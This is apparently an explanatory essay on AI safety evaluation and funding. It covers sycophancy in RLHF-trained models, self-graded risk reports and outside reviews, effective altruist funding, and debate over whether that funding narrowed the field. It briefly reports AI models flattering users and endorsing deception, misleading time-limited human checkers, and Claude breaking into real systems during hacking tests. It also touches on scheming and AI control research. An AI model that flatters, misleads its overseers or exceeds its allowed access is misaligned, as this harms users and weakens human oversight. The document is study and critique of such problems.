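People seem to prefer flattering answers. In 2025 Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments with about 1,600 people, participants rated flattering answers higher and trusted the flattering model more.

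OpenAI ran into this problem with its main product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well on the usual tests, and users in a trial had liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

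The same weakness affects tasks that have a right answer. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people with limited time check a model's answers to questions about long passages. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved more of its answers, but they were correct no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points. Google DeepMind's 2026 debate experiment produced the same failure with an AI judge.

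AI judges now score many of the safety tests too. Desai and colleagues found that they could better predict how similarly two tests ranked models from whether both used an AI judge than from whether both were meant to measure the same thing. A developer who trains a model with one AI judge and tests it with a similar one may not notice if the model has learned to get high scores from both without becoming safer.

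### Companies that grade themselves

A company that wants to release a model also decides which tests to run and how to describe the results. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.

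The survey's crucial question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%. Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic also told staff that it would use the survey to decide whether to rule out the danger.

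METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research enormously without replacing every researcher. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its evidence couldn't establish it. The next conclusion reached this way may be wrong, and readers of the company's report couldn't tell.

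Outside review also has limits. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access that autumn. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time readers couldn't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

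The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts judged them using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, with a cut-off of 3 June. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators and graded each area, and the institute averaged the results on the American scale, where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for "existential safety", meaning plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity, was a D+, according to the institute's two-page summary.

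The index is useful for comparing companies' policies, and its reviewers noticed that four of the leading companies had weakened earlier promises to pause. The index doesn't measure how dangerous the companies' models are, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more about an unchanged model. The letter grades are also less precise than they look. Anthropic would have earned a B−, which is worth 2.7, if a single reviewer had marked it 0.3 higher overall. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

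### What a convincing test would need

Before approving a drug, a medical regulator would want a trial with a comparison group, not just a survey of the maker's staff. It would also want reports of side effects after the drug went on sale. AI companies could provide similar evidence, although at considerable cost.

Outside evaluators would have to choose the tests, keep them secret from the developer and publish the results without needing its permission. Independent checking is rare even in research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. The sample is very small and only one person reviewed it, but such checks can hardly be common.

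The comparison group would be a version of the model trained without the technique, and the evaluators shouldn't know which version is which. They could compare the versions' general capability, their honesty when a pleasing answer is available, and how often each recognised a test. They would need about 4,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual standard of statistical significance, that a technique halves a misbehaviour rate of 1%. That is ten times as many runs as AISI used for each model in its study of cheating.

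Finally, somebody would have to count what goes wrong in real use. Reviewers already rely on this kind of evidence informally. In a March review of the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. But the count depends on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. Staff found a fourth only after preparing records for METR, when they noticed a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. If companies report more incidents next year, they may only have searched more thoroughly,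 so the figures will be of little use until companies search in the same way each time and publish how many tasks they covered.

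## How much of the field's money and staff comes from effective altruism?

People connected with effective altruism have long paid for much of the safety research outside companies. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of Coefficient Giving's money.

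### From $1 million to $1 billion a year

A dataset published online in 2026 lists 323 events in the field's history between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 grants worth $764 million. The compiler gathered them from funders' announcements, tax filings, government documents and the field's own retrospectives. The compiler also found yearly totals for Open Philanthropy's funding of technical safety research, which rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. One grant to OpenAI accounts for $30 million of the 2017 figure.

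The 2021 peak is misleading, because funders and compilers have defined the category differently from year to year. For 2024, the dataset lists about $28 million, taken from Open Philanthropy's public grants database, but Open Philanthropy said it had spent about $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for the same year, because it also counts security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organisations). On this broader definition, commitments reached $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone.

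In 2022 the field briefly had another rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Between February and August his FTX Future Fund made $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety, or about $32 million on a wider estimate. FTX collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give money back. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been a steadier source. His Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mostly to work on AI risk, gave out $42.3 million in 2023, compared with the roughly $46 million Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year.

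### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the reasons for the $30 million grant. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and would receive $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy got no shares in return, but Karnofsky, its executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment.

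OpenAI originally asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself. In the discussion of Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, one participant accepted this explanation, arguing that it would be "a gross misrepresentation" if the grant had really paid for a good safety programme.

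Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano of OpenAI were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Many funders would have been less candid, but the disclosure didn't remove the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy also planned to review in depth, after three years, whether OpenAI had become a positive force for safety. A member of the movement's online forum later looked for a published review and couldn't find one.

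### Did the grant pay for RLHF?

Effective altruists probably didn't pay for most of the work on the 2017 RLHF paper, though Amodei and Christiano, both at OpenAI, were two of its six authors. The paper appeared in June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, when much of the research must already have been under way. Three of the other authors worked at DeepMind, which belonged to Google, and Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Some of the first $10 million may have gone towards Amodei's and Christiano's salaries or computing in the last few weeks, but it can't have been the reason the project began.

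The grant could have contributed more to the next stage. It ran from roughly 2017 to early 2020, when OpenAI's researchers first applied RLHF to language models and began work on summaries. But OpenAI could use the money as it liked, so outsiders can't trace it to a particular experiment. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so it is doubtful that the later work depended on a donor giving $10 million a year.

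In his list, Alexander credits effective altruists for either funding or work, and the case for RLHF rests on the work. The personal connection came before the funding, since Amodei and Christiano were advising the movement's largest funder before it gave OpenAI any money.

### Who gives now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, estimates how much each philanthropic funder gives to AI safety. These are its largest entries, together with Schmidt Sciences:

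| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises wealthy donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Swiss nonprofit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
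| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Many of these figures are guesses. The 2026 estimate for Longview, for example, comes from doubling the January-to-June growth in a total on its website. Some money is also counted twice, because one funder gives through another. Even so, Coefficient Giving is clearly the largest funder, with over 70% of the 2025 total. Most of the other funders have roots in effective altruism or work closely with people who do. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences are exceptions, and their combined share of the total should rise from about 2% in 2025 to 15% in 2026.

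Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) gives a different total. Using a public database of grants, the socialist magazine reports that Coefficient Giving devoted nearly $490 million of roughly $840 million in 2025 to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's own figure for AI is $351 million, or 72% of the $490 million, while the bulletin's estimate of $400 million would be 82%. The category also includes other dangers, and Coefficient Giving spent $65 million on biosecurity that year.

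The database is also incomplete. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. AI therefore received at most about 35% to 40% of that total. Long-term risks as a whole might have received from 49% to 65% of $1 billion, depending on where the $160 million missing from the database went.

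### Governments and laboratories

Governments provided little of the field's money before 2023. The 2026 dataset lists $339 million in government grants, or 44% of the value of all its grants, compared with 54% from philanthropists. The largest amounts are $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency, and $36.5 million for Canada's institute. The dataset's compiler concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023.

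Coefficient Giving's own figures contradict this. The compiler found only $177 million of grants from Open Philanthropy to named recipients in its whole history, barely more than the $168 million the funder says it committed in 2024. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 exceeds all the government money in the dataset, and many of the government figures cover several years, such as Canada's five-year budget. The dataset does show that safety research no longer depends on a few private donors, since the British institute would still have about £50 million a year if Coefficient Giving closed.

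Some important spending is missing. The compiler found no figure for TrojAI, the American intelligence programme, or for the computing power OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. The grants for interpretability total only $1.04 million, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have paid teams to work on it for years. The compiler counts another $268 million invested in safety and security startups separately, because investors expect a profit.

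Laboratories publish little about what they spend on safety, so any total is a guess. Arb Research put safety teams below 5% of staff at each of five companies in 2025, and Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees. If 4% of them, or 212 people, work on safety and each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, Anthropic would be spending $212 million a year, and five companies like it would spend about $1.1 billion. That is twice what all the funders in the bulletin gave in 2025, though less than they expect to give in 2026. If this guess is roughly right, effective altruists provide most of the charitable money for AI safety but provided well under half of all the money in 2025.

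### Who pays for published research

Published papers offer a way to check the movement's reach without relying on funders' accounts. In 2026 researchers used an AI model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

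The researchers then searched the safety papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a model check each match. Open Philanthropy is thanked in 120 papers, or about 5%. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, appears in ten. MATS, a fellowship programme that Open Philanthropy has supported, was the leading organisation behind 48. These counts may overlap.

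About 600 papers, or 26%, have some link to the list. This overstates effective altruism's role, because the list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Google DeepMind alone has researchers on 107 papers. The share with a visible link to the movement's funders or programmes is probably between 5% and 26%, and nearer the lower figure. The trend is clearer, with the share linked to the list falling from five of nine safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. Organisations on the list published more each year, but other researchers' output grew much faster.

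These figures understate the movement's role in some areas. Much safety research appears only in blog posts, company reports and preprints. The conferences accepted nine papers on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned, and five on models trained to misbehave, though laboratories take both subjects seriously. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Scientists who benefited from a fellowship years earlier may also have no reason to mention it. The researchers' own project received a grant from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety.

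### People who move between funders and laboratories

Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. The team's conclusions helped the funder decide what to support. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character and constitution of its commercial model, Claude. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but said he was speaking only for himself.

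Others have had ties to a funder and a laboratory at the same time. Luke Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI at Coefficient Giving for many years, also sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz and FTX were early investors in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit.

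People also move in the other direction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, now leads a new research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for it, its largest AI safety grant so far and about as much as the dataset records for the whole British institute. Coefficient Giving has also set up a programme to find and fund more laboratory employees to start their own safety projects.

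These careers show close ties, but they don't establish how many laboratory employees are effective altruists. Counting them would be difficult even with a complete staff list, because people disagree about who qualifies. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement in the movement to 2008. Amodei said in 2023 that he wasn't an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic and married Karnofsky, said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. Shultz believes neither of them. The movement may have influenced their choices whatever they call themselves, but its influence on them doesn't make every Anthropic employee a member.

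### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Much of that wealth may go to charity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates it into three parts:

- Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion of their own shares, by one estimate. Anthropic matches these gifts with up to three shares for every one pledged, which could add another $53 billion at a price of $95 a share.
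- The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

The founders' promise is the least certain, because Anthropic describes it in its filing as voluntary and revocable. It also doesn't require them to give up control. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the founders cast a majority of shareholder votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

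Very little of this has reached charities. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some founders may have to wait until that November. Donors can also leave the shares in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction immediately and lets them choose charities later. These funds don't have to give away a minimum amount each year.

Not all of this money is meant for AI safety. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund may help workers affected by AI or pay money directly to particular groups of people. Pollard found that charities working on poverty and animal welfare were also preparing for donations from employees. But even a small share would greatly increase the field's funding. The company's fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $144 billion on 23 November. One percent of that would be $1.4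 billion, nearly three times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2024 and 2025 combined.

AI safety research, which once relied on Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, could therefore come to rely on donations from Anthropic's employees. Moskovitz made his money before he took an interest in AI safety, but the employees would be giving away shares whose value depends on the success of a laboratory that safety researchers are supposed to examine.

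### Does the movement fund itself?

Jacobin argues that effective altruism has become a way to support an insular group of people around the technology industry. By its figures, Coefficient Giving spent about $150 million on global health and development in 2025, less than a third of what went to long-term risks. It also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own test for a good cause, which is that a problem should be important, neglected and tractable. It says the problem isn't tractable because nobody has a reliable plan for making advanced AI safe, and that a field with a $1.5 trillion company in it can hardly be neglected. In Jacobin's view, the money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships for other effective altruists.

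Jacobin's point about neglect confuses a company's valuation with spending on safety. Investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect it to sell AI, and we can infer almost nothing from that figure about how much anyone spends on safety. Jacobin's point about tractability is stronger, since nobody can yet show that current methods will work on superhuman models. But a funder can still reasonably pay for research on a problem that nobody knows how to solve, as medical charities do.

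Paying people in the field isn't suspicious in itself either, since a cancer charity also gives most of its research money to cancer researchers, many of whom know one another. The more important question is whether outsiders have a fair chance of getting a grant, and Jacobin has a point there. Coefficient Giving finds most of its AI grants through its own research rather than through applications. To work faster, it now usually requires active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated the grant. In an earlier discussion on the movement's forum, a critic complained that alignment researchers seemed almost to need to be friends with Open Philanthropy's staff to get money. Another member replied that funders and researchers in Berkeley did go to the same parties and sometimes dated, but mainly because so many people in the field had moved there to work together.

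Some of Coefficient Giving's recent decisions count against the charge. It approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In July 2026, four months before Jacobin's article, it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to health and poverty charities, to $1 billion. That month, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also said that there was plenty of room for other organisations and that he didn't expect his own to be overwhelmingly dominant.

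Neither side has a list of grants showing how many recipients had worked with, lived with or received money from the people who chose them, which would settle the matter. The 2026 dataset can't supply one because it records recipients only in free-text notes. Jacobin's figures show that the movement's largest funder spends more on long-term risks than on global health, but not that the funder chooses recipients because they are effective altruists. That charge will be easier to test, and more serious if true, once Anthropic's employees can give away their shares and the public can see whether the money goes to their former colleagues.

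## Has the funding network narrowed what the field studies and believes?

Relying on a few like-minded funders could distort a field even if every grant went to a deserving researcher. Critics charge that researchers may pick topics because funders like them, that a close-knit group may be too easy on its own results, and that funders may use their money to spread their view of AI through governments. These three charges need different evidence, since a field's choice of topics can be poor even when its research is careful, and vice versa.

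### Do research topics follow the money?

*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, cites funding as evidence of the influence of fears about superintelligence. It points to $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research and to OpenAI's grants for aligning "superhuman AI systems". But funders naturally pay for work they think is important, so whether they narrowed the field depends on whether researchers would otherwise have worked on something else.

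In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine how the AI safety community passes on its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job at a technology company and spends evenings reading forum posts about making language models safer. By then one community has shaped the student's career, reading and idea of what is worth working on. The researchers conclude that the community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge, and that its members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations give it a lasting voice in debates about AI.

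This is a plausible account of how an outlook spreads, but it doesn't measure how often that happens or show that any result is wrong. The researchers also chose not to study other communities in depth, so readers can't tell how unusual this one is, given that people in other fields, such as cancer research, also share values, conferences and career paths.

Shazeda Ahmed gave a more specific example in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. She said the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and they treated the money as an ordinary grant without asking about the ideology behind it. Ahmed considers this a sign of the movement's reach. It also shows that the money went to people who didn't share the movement's beliefs.

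If topics followed grants, money should usually arrive before the papers. The 2026 dataset on the field's history, which its compiler describes in *A genealogy of AI safety*, allows a rough check, because it sets grants beside yearly counts of papers found by keyword. The results are mixed:

- Papers on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset has only about $1 million in grants for the subject.
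- Papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 to 1,777 over the same years, with no grants listed under reward modelling at all.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities have about $97 million in grants, nearly all from 2024 and 2025 and most of it from governments. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 before any of that money arrived.
- AI control fits the critics' account better. Redwood Research received $32 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX between 2021 and 2023, and had a formal research agenda on control by 2023. Papers on the subject increased only later.

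Grants therefore seem to matter most for small subjects that companies and universities haven't yet taken up. But the dataset understates funders' influence even on interpretability, because it counts training programmes separately, and a fellowship that teaches fifty people interpretability will produce interpretability papers.

Some researchers think the funding network has narrowed the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for reverse-engineering networks "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a similar point as a joke in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Some language researchers also complain that newcomers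 skip the mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. If funders and Anthropic's leaders wanted the same thing, their influence is hard to separate. Hendrycks's own centre received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, which evidently didn't stop him from criticising grantmakers.

Published AI safety research as a whole is much broader than critics describe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases of academic work and selected 383 papers that gave making AI safe as a motive. They sorted the papers by risk into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier unreliable. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes work on whether an agent would let people correct it, which is much closer to what the field is known for. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry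 that presenting safety as a matter of human extinction drives away researchers who care about it for other reasons.

The review's method partly determined its result, because the search terms were variations of "safe", "robust" and "align". Someone who wrote about robust classifiers in 2018 may never have considered themselves part of AI safety. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where the movement's researchers publish much of their work. The review shows that the subject is broad, but it can't show that the people effective altruists fund have broad interests.

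### The gap between safety and ethics

A field can also become narrow when its researchers rarely work with those in neighbouring fields. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across the thousands of conference papers they had sorted into safety and ethics, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side. Random pairing would have given about 50%, since the two groups were of similar size. They also found that 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

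The 83% is probably too high as a measure of the separation, because an author's label depends on the keywords in their papers. Coauthors share a paper's keywords, so they tend to get the same label even if neither avoids the other community. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the link between coauthorship and labels. And among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both kinds of terms.

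Roytburg and Miller's warning that the link between the communities depends on very few people is also weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two sides, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few scientists having a great many co-authors, as happens in almost any field.

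A real gap remains, but the study has no data on funding, so it can't show whether effective altruists' money caused the gap. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding, conferences and university departments, as well as two disagreements about substance. Ethics researchers argue that speculation about future catastrophe takes talent and money away from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a training process.

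The separation could still cause practical problems. RLHF trains a model on the preferences of whoever the company hires, and ethics researchers had long asked whose values a system represents. Both communities also want to explain what a model is doing. Safety researchers want to detect deception, and ethics researchers want to find out why a model treated somebody unfairly. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests in which a model would have to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time.

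### Who checks the work?

The second charge is about the quality of the research. AI safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints or forum posts, without waiting for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Other machine-learning researchers also rely on preprints, and peer review in computer science is often poor. But the safety community has gone further than most. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

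Personal ties also affect who gets in. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that he has to vet strangers, whereas with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". Hiring acquaintances is a sensible way to save time, but it tends to bring in the same kind of person. A critic on the movement's forum had made a similar complaint about grants. Transformer disclosed in the article that it gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving.

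The most serious scientific criticism concerns research on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, mostly at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. After exciting early reports, Herbert Terrace studied video of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that it had mostly been copying its trainers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that most claims about scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected superintelligence soon. They took the danger seriously and wanted better evidence for it. Their warning matters for some safety techniques, because a company can't tell whether training has reduced scheming if researchers are too quick to see it.

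People in the safety community do disagree about standard views. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) asked 17 experts how AI might cause a disaster, how people might prevent one and what mistakes the community had made. Many gave the traditional answer that misaligned AI might take over, but there was more opposition to standard views than McLean had expected. Seventeen people are too few to measure the range of opinion, and all of them already worked in the field.

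Members of the field have also published results that count against ideas it favours. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes outperformed the sparse autoencoders it had spent years on. METR, whose founders and staff have many ties to laboratories and to effective altruist funders, found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support one of the company's safety conclusions. These publications show that the field doesn't only protect its friends, but they are individual cases, and nobody knows how many disappointing results went unpublished.

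Defenders often say that a claim can be true whoever makes it. That is correct, but the source does affect how far to trust a claim that nobody else has checked. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a new safety technique works. A careful outside team would report success 90% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If that team reports success, the chance that the technique works rises to 79%:

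0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

Now suppose the technique's enthusiastic inventors would report success 50% of the time even if it doesn't work. Their report raises the chance that it works only to 44%. If the outside team then repeats the experiment and also succeeds, the chance rises to 87%. The inventors' enthusiasm hardly matters after independent confirmation, so the shortage of independent replications is a bigger problem than the friendships.

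Much of the interest in safety now comes from outside the network. The study that searched conference papers for ties to safety organisations and their funders found none in 84% of the safety papers accepted in 2026. Canada has its own government safety institute, and Australia has budgeted $19.7 million for one. Not all government support is independent, though. Britain's institute recruited from the community, and its Alignment Project combines money from governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists. The American intelligence agencies' TrojAI programme is a clearer example of independent interest, because the agencies had their own reasons to look for hidden faults in AI systems. Such interest shows that the problems aren't an invention of effective altruists, but it doesn't confirm any particular solution.

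### Fellows in Congress

The third charge became widely known in October 2023, when Politico published an investigation by Bordelon (2023), *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Bordelon says it "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The three senators leading work on AI under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

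The network extended beyond the fellows. Open Philanthropy had given the Georgetown think tank CSET $97 million and the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023 alone. RAND's chief executive also sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. In April 2023 the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing proposal to outside policy groups, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the proposal wasn't final. A week after Bordelon's article, Matsakis (2023) found in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that most of the capital's new AI think tanks also had links to effective altruism.

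Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this would lead Congress to neglect existing harms such as bias and misinformation. She also argued that only a few companies could meet licensing rules, so the rules would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to help write laws on subjects in which their funder had a stake.

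Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation funded many people in AI policy who didn't share its concern about catastrophe, and that it had not been actively involved in screening or placing fellows. He said licensing would burden the richest developers most, since smaller ones weren't building such dangerous systems. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon didn't select for belief in long-term risks or send fellows to particular offices. Both men pointed out that other organisations pay for congressional fellows, which a 1970 law allows. Zwetsloot added that government ought to have enough experts of its own.

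Some of these answers are more convincing than others. In a 2022 document about the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't require any particular worldview. The wording still signals a preference. Levine also described the 2017 grant to OpenAI as support for "work on AI safety", although OpenAI had been free to spend it on anything.

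Bordelon established that the network had unusual access, but not that it had control. The senators' offices said that fellows worked under senior staff and that the senators made the decisions. Mitt Romney's remark that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul" is some evidence of persuasion. Yet the network was divided on licensing, which Sam Altman supported and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed. It also lost some important fights. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for harm, and President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 senior American officials were attacking effective altruism by name. The network had more success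 in Britain, where Bordelon reported that researchers close to effective altruism largely dominated the government's work on advanced AI.

### The ideological critique

Some critics think the problem lies in underlying beliefs as well as grants. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the effort to build AGI grew out of a group of related ideologies. Gebru co-wrote the study of bias in face-analysis programs. Torres, a philosopher, spent ten years in the movement they now criticise and worked on AI safety. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these are hopes of improving human beings through technology, living among superintelligent machines and spreading through space, together with beliefs about how to reason and do good. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle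 to twentieth-century eugenics, and say that its discriminatory attitudes survive in systems that harm marginalised people. They also accuse developers of using talk of "safety" to avoid accountability.

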